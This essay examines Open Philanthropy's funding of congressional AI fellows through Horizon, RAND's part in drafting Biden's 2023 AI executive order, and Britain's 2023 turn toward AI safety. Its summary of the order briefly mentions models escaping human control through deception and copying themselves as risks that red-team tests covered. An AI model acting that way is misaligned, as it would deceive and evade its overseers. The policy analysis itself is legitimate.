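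The fellowships were a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent in Washington. It gave CSET $55 million before the centre opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, together more than thirty times the cost of the first cohort of fellows. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later went to the Biden White House and then to RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Open Philanthropy made several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence and foreign policy. One, in 2020, went specifically to the researcher Paul Scharre, who has since argued for licensing advanced AI. CSET told Politico that it alone decides what to research and recommend, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions.

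These grants mattered to the fellowship because the organisations that received them also hosted its fellows. One of the first 15 fellows worked at CSET, so Open Philanthropy was funding both her and most of CSET.

Politico then listed the funder's connections with OpenAI and Anthropic, widely seen as the leading companies in the field. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once lived with her brother Dario, who runs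 the company. Helen Toner, the secretary of Horizon's three-member board in 2022, was also a director of OpenAI.

### Testing the charge

The conflict-of-interest charge holds only if Open Philanthropy paid for fellows who worked on AI policy, it or its leaders had a stake in the content of that policy, and that stake could have affected the fellows' judgement. Critics also complain that outsiders could not see any of this and so could not take it into account.

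Nobody seriously disputes the payments. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, stressed that Horizon was separate and that the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even when the programme was its own. Under the 2021 call for applications, the foundation had a slightly larger role, since a fellow could stay for a second term only if both Open Philanthropy and the host agreed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, overstated the AI industry's role when he said that it was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The known funder was a foundation, and only some of the fellows had worked for AI companies.

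The financial interest is real but more complicated than it looks. Levine called it "misguided" to suppose that the foundation, its funders or its grantees wanted to make money. He said the OpenAI grant bought no shares, that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and that strict rules would cost companies like Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Many experts dispute the last point, but an investor in Anthropic has an interest in regulation if it would raise or lower the company's value. If Levine is right about the costs, Moskovitz was paying people who might promote rules that would cost him money, which would be good evidence of sincerity but wouldn't remove the conflict.

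Moskovitz pledged that any returns from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work, and he later transferred the stake to charity. That addresses the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has an institutional interest, because it can make more grants if Anthropic does well. Karnofsky's position is harder to dismiss. Federal ethics law treats a spouse's shares as an official's own. Karnofsky was not an official, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who helps decide how to spend money on AI policy.

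People at Anthropic also disagreed about which rules they wanted. In June 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, which critics thought the network was promoting to benefit the company.

The critics' case is weakest on how any of these interests could have influenced a fellow's work. Nobody has produced an instruction from Open Philanthropy or Horizon to a fellow. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That rule is hard to apply to a donor whose general views are well known, but it does rule out explicit orders.

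Selection is a more plausible route, and the sentence in the recruitment document is the best evidence for it. But Zwetsloot and Levine both say that nobody screened applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy's published biographies of the first 15 fellows fit their account fairly well, because a strict test of belief would not have produced such a mix of backgrounds. Three had worked at institutes concerned with existential or other long-term risks: the Cambridge centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Three others had worked on algorithmic bias, fairness or AI ethics, and one of those had organised for Data for Black Lives, a group that Politico later counted among the network's opponents. Most of the rest came from public health, arms control, physics or computer science, and one had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia.

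Some milder self-selection probably occurred anyway, because a foundation known for worrying about catastrophe will attract applicants who share that worry, even without asking about it. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism jobs board, places the programme under "Global catastrophic risks". University careers offices, including those at Binghamton and Rutgers, now advertise it as well, so the applicant pool may have become more ordinary over time.

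The Senate offices answered differently, saying that members make their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said the biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's would not say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's did not reply. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chipmaking and research, and that the committee had since hired the fellow permanently.

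Supervision is a good safeguard against a fellow who tries to slip something into a bill. It works less well when a fellow sincerely gives one-sided advice, because supervisors need technical knowledge to notice the slant. Heinrich's senior aides probably lacked that knowledge, since he would have had less need of the fellow if they could have judged technical advice on AI themselves.

Once an office hires a fellow, taxpayers pay the salary and the financial tie to Horizon ends. This reduces the conflict of interest as defined above, because the employee no longer depends on the donor. Critics who worry about ideology may still consider a hire worse than a fellowship, since the person stays for years.

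### Did bias follow?

A conflict of interest doesn't require actual bias, but people understandably want to know whether there was any. The most specific case so far concerns computer chips. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had introduced the GAIN AI Act after hosting a Horizon fellow. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped write the bill. Two other fellows' profiles on Horizon's site mention export controls, and one describes work supporting those controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

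This shows that fellows worked on a subject the funder's allies cared about, but it is poor evidence that they changed anyone's mind. Many national-security hawks also wanted export controls, and would have wanted them even if nobody had worried about extinction. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme worked through both parties. A person close to the institute told the paper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls or effective altruism, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

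The evidence about think tanks is more troubling, though much of it is anonymous. Several researchers interviewed for a later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, asked for anonymity because they feared losing grants. One said that lawmakers kept hearing about existential risk until they took it for granted. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who spoke on the record, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed staff to describe issues as catastrophic to win more money from Open Philanthropy. The centre, which hosted two of the first 15 fellows, replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the foundation had never paid it to work on existential risks.

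Connell's account describes an institutional interest, in which an organisation's work shifts towards subjects the donor will pay for without anyone taking a bribe. The account comes from one former employee and the employer contradicts it, so it can't establish how common this was. But CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, and an organisation that depends so heavily on one donor has reason to consider that donor's reaction even if the donor never contacts it.

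Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that people had also derided its early work on pandemics as speculative before COVID. This was a fair point about the risk, but a funder can be right about a danger and still have too much influence on the debate. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, complained that many technologists disagreed with the network but had no funding to organise a reply.

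### Why offices take fellows at all

Supporters and critics agree that the network filled a gap in Congress's technical expertise. Congress used to have its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports over 23 years before a Republican majority closed it in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (from an outlet that the same foundation funds) describes a partial replacement, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up in 2019. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but it covers all of science and technology. Companies are also willing to explain AI to legislators. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, and Meta spent $26 million.

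Congressional offices have therefore wanted fellows for years. Open Philanthropy justified its programme in 2021 by noting that each fellow from TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists on Capitol Hill, had received seven offers in 2020. In 2019 a hundred offices had wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Horizon's defenders cite both programmes as proof that it does nothing unusual.

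TechCongress is comparable in size. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), it has placed 140 people since Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, founded it, and about two-thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofits. One graduate, Victoria Houed, had asked to work on consumer protection. She was placed in the Speaker's office, where she helped write a report on competition in digital markets. Moore copied the idea from a programme, funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, that sends health professionals to Congress. The foundation's fortune came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, so outside funders with a stake in the subject were paying for fellows in Congress long before the argument about AI.

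Unlike the AAAS, Horizon started with essentially one donor, and that donor had a well-known view on the main question Horizon's fellows would face. The AAAS, a scientific society with members in every discipline, has interests too, but they are more diffuse. But the programmes are also financially linked. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another digest of tax data, shows that Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS.

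Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as former Google executive Eric Schmidt, who had also paid to place people around Washington. If so, private funding of government experts is a general problem, and a rule that applied only to people worried about extinction would be hard to defend.

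### What disclosure would settle

Venkatasubramanian also said the arrangement was "all kind of hidden". This was largely wrong for the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy's website named all 15 fellows, their hosts and the total cost. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had a better complaint. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the link with Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies, and asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using an ostensibly independent foundation to pay foreign-policy staff. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

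The existing rules don't achieve this. A Senate supervisor's report on a fellow's outside pay may name only Horizon, and not the donors behind the donor-advised funds that support it. Congress could publish a register that lists each fellow, the original donors above some threshold, those donors' holdings in affected companies, and the bills the fellow works on. Britain already publishes a simpler register for its all-party groups. People could then see who paid for Horizon's first year without adding up tax returns, and Banks's voters could see whether a fellow had worked on his chip bill.

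Disclosure would do little about the selection of fellows. A register can show that Moskovitz paid for a fellow, but not whether a fellow funded by a different donor would have told the senator something else. Disclosure might even falsely reassure an office that declaring a conflict has dealt with it.

Stretton wanted a stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on issues where their funder has a policy interest. That would keep Horizon's AI specialists from working on AI and, if applied evenly, would exclude the health fellows too. A narrower rule seems more workable. Fellows could advise on AI in general but not draft text that would directly affect a company in which their funder, or a senior person at the funder, has a stake. In 2023, this rule would have kept Horizon's fellow from working on Blumenthal's licensing bill.

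The only complete remedy is for Congress to pay its own experts. Zwetsloot himself said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also trains congressional staff, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress has the authority to create one but doesn't seem to want to.

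## RAND and the 2023 executive order: when does advice become influence?

Congress passed no major AI law in 2023, so the main American action that year came from the White House. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions about AI. Researchers at RAND, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped with it. In a 2024 letter, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused RAND of an "outsized role" in the drafting. RAND says its researchers supplied expertise because policymakers asked for it. Both accounts could be true, depending on what counts as influence.

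### Access, assistance and influence

An adviser has access when officials listen. Three witnesses had the same access in March 2023, when they testified at a Senate committee hearing on AI (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, 2023). They were Jason Matheny, RAND's president; Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online; and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who later that year called the network's warnings "speculative science fiction".

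Technical assistance means that an expert helps officials reach an aim they have already chosen, for example by suggesting how to measure the size of an AI model. An adviser has influence only if the government does something different because of the advice.

According to Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation", because it made the initial recommendations for key provisions. Recommending a provision first is relevant but doesn't prove influence, since other advisers may have recommended the same thing and officials may have wanted it already. Showing influence requires evidence that the adviser proposed the provision, that the government adopted it, and that it would probably not have appeared otherwise. The last is the hardest to establish, because no one can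 observe what the order would have contained without RAND.

### Matheny, Alstott and the grants

Matheny had spent much of his career in government. He directed IARPA, which funds advanced research for the intelligence agencies, and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He then founded CSET at Georgetown, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and became head of RAND. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five members have no financial interest in the company but can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority.

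Matheny was therefore a trustee when Biden signed the order. He left that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. RAND had already reviewed the position and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses personal profit, but a trustee still has a duty to Anthropic's mission, and the fellows' critics worried about institutional interests of this kind.

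In 2017 Matheny told an effective altruism conference that government jobs offered "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. A former Defense Department official quoted in the Fox News article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* called what followed a deliberate plan to "infiltrate" government and think tanks. The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted effective altruists to have influence, but it doesn't show that they influenced an executive order signed six years later.

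His colleague Jeff Alstott had worked at IARPA and in the White House before RAND. On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he stressed it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the plan was unfinished.

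Two days before that email, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser had published a similar list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). He favoured licences for large computing clusters and the most capable models, along with security rules and independent testing. He presented these as his own opinions and wrote that none of the ideas was original to him.

Muehlhauser also recommended Open Philanthropy's first 2023 gift to RAND, $5.5 million in April. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records that Matheny could spend it at his discretion and chose a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Politico reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity, although Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift of $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records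 a further $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. The April and October gifts make up the $16 million that Cruz cited.

RAND runs four research centres for the federal government and depended on Open Philanthropy far less than CSET did. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its results. Open Philanthropy chose RAND partly because it admired Matheny's earlier work, so there is little reason to think the money changed his mind or Alstott's. More probably, the gifts let people who already held these views hire more staff and write more.

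### What companies had to report

*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), AGORA's archive copy of the order, shows how limited the requirement was. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied to any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or escaping human control through deception.

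Such a company had to report:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and how it secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done about them.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the reports had to cover tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, software attacks or attempts to influence events, and whether it could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

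The Commerce Department could later set its own technical thresholds. Until then, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The duty also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

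Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations, one fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6×10<sup>26</sup>, well above the threshold and about 23 times as much as GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which GPT-4 would exceed, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the European duties are also more extensive.

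The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, but a company can work out the amount before training starts. Under the American order, this measure determined which companies had to report. The order did not require them to get a licence, and a company could still release a model after reporting alarming test results.

### How closely the order followed RAND's advice

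On 22 June 2023, four months before the order, Matheny (2023) asked Congress in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. The order required reports on all three and set the same threshold for training runs, but its threshold for clusters was much higher, at tens of thousands of the best chips of 2023.

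In September, Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", so the advice evidently moved at least one legislator. Cruz later claimed that the executive order captured all six recommendations, but the match is looser than that.

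| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters, with a higher threshold; told Commerce to propose rules on identifying foreign customers |
| Make developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations keep them secure | Made developers above the same threshold report their security measures |
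| Have independent assessors review models before, during and after training, with a power to hold back unsafe ones | Made companies report their own red-team results; created no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Created no safe harbour; set up an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure |
| Make providers of gene synthesis and makers of the machines check their customers | Ordered a screening framework that included customer checks, and tied federal research funding to it |
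| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | Ordered the same framework, without setting a length |

The order dealt with five of the six subjects in Alstott's recommendations, but on the most important ones it only required companies to report, whereas he had wanted them to take action. It also left out the licensing plan he had circulated in April, which would have needed Congress to pass a law. His six recommendations did not name the Defense Production Act, so the legal basis may well have been the administration's own idea.

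Alstott's testimony also came late, in September. If RAND's staff were already working on the order by then, his testimony could resemble it because he knew what the drafts contained. Matheny's June testimony is better evidence that RAND proposed the reporting rule and the number.

### The evidence about the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 on a recording of a RAND meeting held days before Biden signed the order. Relying on that report, Cruz wrote in his letter that Matheny openly acknowledged at the meeting that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Cruz added that a senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which covers safety and security. This is strong evidence that RAND proposed provisions. Together with the final text, it also supports the claim that the White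 House adopted some of them, at least the threshold and the reporting requirements.

According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson responded by describing the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which meets the proposal condition. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had responded to requests from policymakers. These statements are consistent if Matheny left the work to his staff. The requests make it more plausible that RAND provided technical assistance, but officials also ask for proposals when they have none of their own.

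Cruz added little first-hand evidence. He listed Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny had left, and he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although Moskovitz and Tuna were its main funders. He also treated section 4 as a plan to control speech, but its duty to report training runs and security measures offers little support for that reading. Most usefully, he asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A full answer that included the drafts would let people compare RAND's wording with the final text.

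In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported findings from records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While Matheny worked in the White House, he had hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that nobody outside the White House gave him orders. He pointed out that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

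The records are evidence only of access. They show how someone from a centre funded by Open Philanthropy came to work in the White House, but they do not cover the order's wording, and Matheny left the administration sixteen months before Biden signed it. Taxpayers reimbursed Buchanan's salary, so his case also differs from that of a Senate fellow paid by a donor.

### Would the provisions have appeared without RAND?

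Others were recommending much the same thing. In the month after Matheny's testimony, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example threshold. That July, CNAS (2023) advised the White House science office on the same class of models. It recommended that the government require strong cybersecurity from AI companies as a condition of federal contracts, and that Congress create a regulator for the most advanced models. Officials could have found a threshold and a case for oversight elsewhere if RAND had said nothing.

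But Open Philanthropy also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI and CNAS, and the alternatives to RAND came largely from this same network. The other proposals therefore weaken the case that RAND itself was necessary, while supporting the case that the network was. Muehlhauser's list supports this reading because it repeated ideas already familiar among people he knew.

The White House also had its own staff, who could have written a reporting rule. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, traced the later careers of 35 former Biden staffers whose work had involved AI policy in a critical review. Officials who worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks had reason to want such a rule, and Sam Altman had urged Congress to go further and license advanced AI.

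RAND probably influenced section 4. The shared number and the written drafts make it unlikely that its staff only tidied up what officials had already decided. RAND probably shaped how the reporting rule worked and whom it covered. There is much weaker evidence that, without RAND's involvement, Biden would have signed an order with no reporting rule.

### The rest of the order

*By the Numbers*, from Stanford's institute for AI policy and research (HAI), counted 150 requirements in the order, most of them outside section 4.2. Biden set out eight principles, none of which mentions extinction. The one on labour called for workers to have a say through collective bargaining and warned against undue surveillance at work. Another committed the government to act against discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and a third to protect people's personal data.

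Critics of the network had contributed too. The order's principle on civil rights cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, has a respectable claim by the same test to have influenced that part. Fox News offered much weaker evidence when it suggested that the order mirrored effective altruist goals by linking AI's benefits to "mitigating its substantial risks", a phrase that almost anyone regulating a technology could have written.

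But counting the order's requirements understates RAND's importance. Most of the order told federal agencies what to do, whereas section 4.2 put a duty on private companies. A few lines in that section mattered more to OpenAI or Anthropic than many pages about how agencies should use AI.

### Revocation and what survived

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty, which many in the industry had seen as government overreach. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million for RAND that May, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion. RAND told Fox News that much of its analysis now dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan.

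The number also remained in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny of AI models, and California's SB 53 uses that threshold to define which models it covers. Once one government adopts a figure, later drafters can copy it without asking where it came from, so whoever supplied this one may have had more effect on later laws than on the order itself.

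In 2026 the Trump White House considered an order that would go further than Biden's. According to Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, part of the plan would require government testing and approval before companies could release their models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Alstott had recommended a similar pre-release review in 2023, but Biden left it out of his order. The new proposal came up as officials met companies about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that could threaten cybersecurity, which suggests that a frightening enough model can lead a president to consider such a review even when he has rejected the earlier order.

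## Why London changed its position in 2023

In a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the British government mentioned existential risk as one example of the unlikely dangers that officials should monitor. By September a government taskforce was hiring researchers to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety. The Conservatives were in office throughout, so a change of party can't explain the shift.

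### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials make sudden changes like this, taking up an idea after ignoring it for years. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his model, problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. People come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a striking new statistic. Meanwhile, specialists work out proposals that nobody in power has asked for. Politics changes with elections, new leaders and shifts in public mood.

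A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. It may close within months, because ministers lose interest or feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time, money or reputation promoting a proposal and connecting it to a problem. They often have the proposal before they find the problem. American supporters of public transport, for example, offered it as the answer to traffic jams, then air pollution, then the energy crisis.

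If Kingdon is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether lobbying or events changed the government's position. Lobbyists may have no effect until something happens, and an alarmed minister without a proposal may do nothing. But the model is easy to apply in hindsight, since one can find a problem, a proposal and some politics behind almost any decision. It helps sort the British evidence but can't show what caused the change.

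### The groundwork, 2021 to 2022

The pandemic gave people who studied extreme risks their first good chance to influence policy in London. In *Future Proof*, published in June 2021, Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) compared the moment to 1945, when Britain rebuilt its economy and founded the National Health Service. They wanted the country to become a global leader in resilience to extreme risks, and thought tens of millions of pounds would achieve a great deal. Several of them worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, and their publisher, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank that puts policymakers in touch with academics.

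The Future of Humanity Institute summarised the report's recommendations, which included a chief risk officer for the government, a national biosecurity centre and more money for technical research on AI safety. The institute wrote in its announcement of a "rare window of opportunity". The AI dangers it listed were fairly ordinary, such as accidents, malicious use and unexpected behaviour in cars or military equipment. But Toby Ord, who helped lead the report, added his own estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes within a century.

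These people closely fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs, and they already knew officials. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to the biography in Ord and Mercer's report. Angus Mercer, who ran the think tank, had been a policy adviser and speechwriter at the Department for International Development, according to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists some ideas from effective altruism among its inspirations, alongside social justice and corporate risk management.

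Mercer had urged ministers to make extreme risks central to their forthcoming AI strategy. In the strategy, published that September, the government said it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The government also promised to assess long-term AI safety and to discuss more general AI with the security services. The timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Mercer and his colleagues helped get the sentence about AGI included.

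The sentence also had little effect on the rest of the policy. The regulation chapter of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* dealt with fairness, bias, accountability and privacy. Ministers wanted the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation system" for governing AI, and promised a white paper on it for early 2022.

A House of Lords committee also examined extreme risks, publishing *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Martin Rees, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, was a member, but the inquiry extended beyond the network. CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre whose founding head also sat on the committee, records 85 witnesses and 99 written submissions. The summary in the Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* names pandemics, biological threats, climate change and space weather, but not AI. The committee found the government poorly prepared for "high-impact-low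 probability" risks. In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report, which committed them to very little.

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the think tank kept pressing their case. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* called extreme risks a "natural area" for British leadership because the country already had the experts. By the end of 2022 the groups had proposals, contacts, a sympathetic sentence in an official strategy and an argument that would appeal to a prime minister's pride, but the government did not yet treat AI as an urgent danger.

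### March to September 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the signers.

The UK government's white paper came out a week later, more than a year late. It proposed a central team to track risks that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from AGI. The Lords report used similar wording, but risk planners often use the phrase. The government explained in the next paragraph that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Officials had presumably drafted most of this before GPT-4 and the letter, so it is a good record of the government's position before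 that spring's alarm. A researcher quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk found even this mention "encouraging" and looked forward to advising on the new team.

On 13 April the Financial Times published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Later that month ministers committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. According to TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies well, helped design the taskforce that spring.

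Warnings then came from people whom ministers could not easily dismiss. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for regulation in mid-May, and a few days later Sunak and other leaders called for "guardrails" at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, according to Verdict's timeline.

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". In March the phrase had been only an example of what a future team might monitor.

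TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he asked why the three men had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in the autumn and got each to agree that the government could examine new models before release.

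The dates in this account don't quite fit. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen a copy while the organisers were still collecting signatures, or the two people may be remembering separate conversations as one. If he had an early copy, somebody close to the organisers was probably already in contact with Downing Street, which would matter for any judgement about lobbying.

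Hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence declaration, including Hinton, Bengio and Sunak's three visitors. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic". Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during his first visit to the White House as prime minister. The following week he told a technology conference in London that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models.

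On 18 June, Sunak put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says the taskforce would be modelled on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, with a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. Two months earlier, he had publicly called for the race to build AI to slow down. His new job gave him a budget but no power to make developers slow down.

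The taskforce's purpose narrowed over the same months. In April it was meant both to make AI safer and to seize its "extraordinary opportunities", and in May ministers still expected it to help improve public services. By 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took its new name and published its first progress report, Hogarth described the mission as building a team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The funding came before the panic of late May, but the emphasis on extreme risk grew after it.

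### Who advised the taskforce

Hogarth's progress report shows how little AI expertise the government had. When he arrived in June, his department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to join. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety. Peter Haas argued that expert communities gain influence when officials are uncertain, as officials in a department with only one specialist were likely to be.

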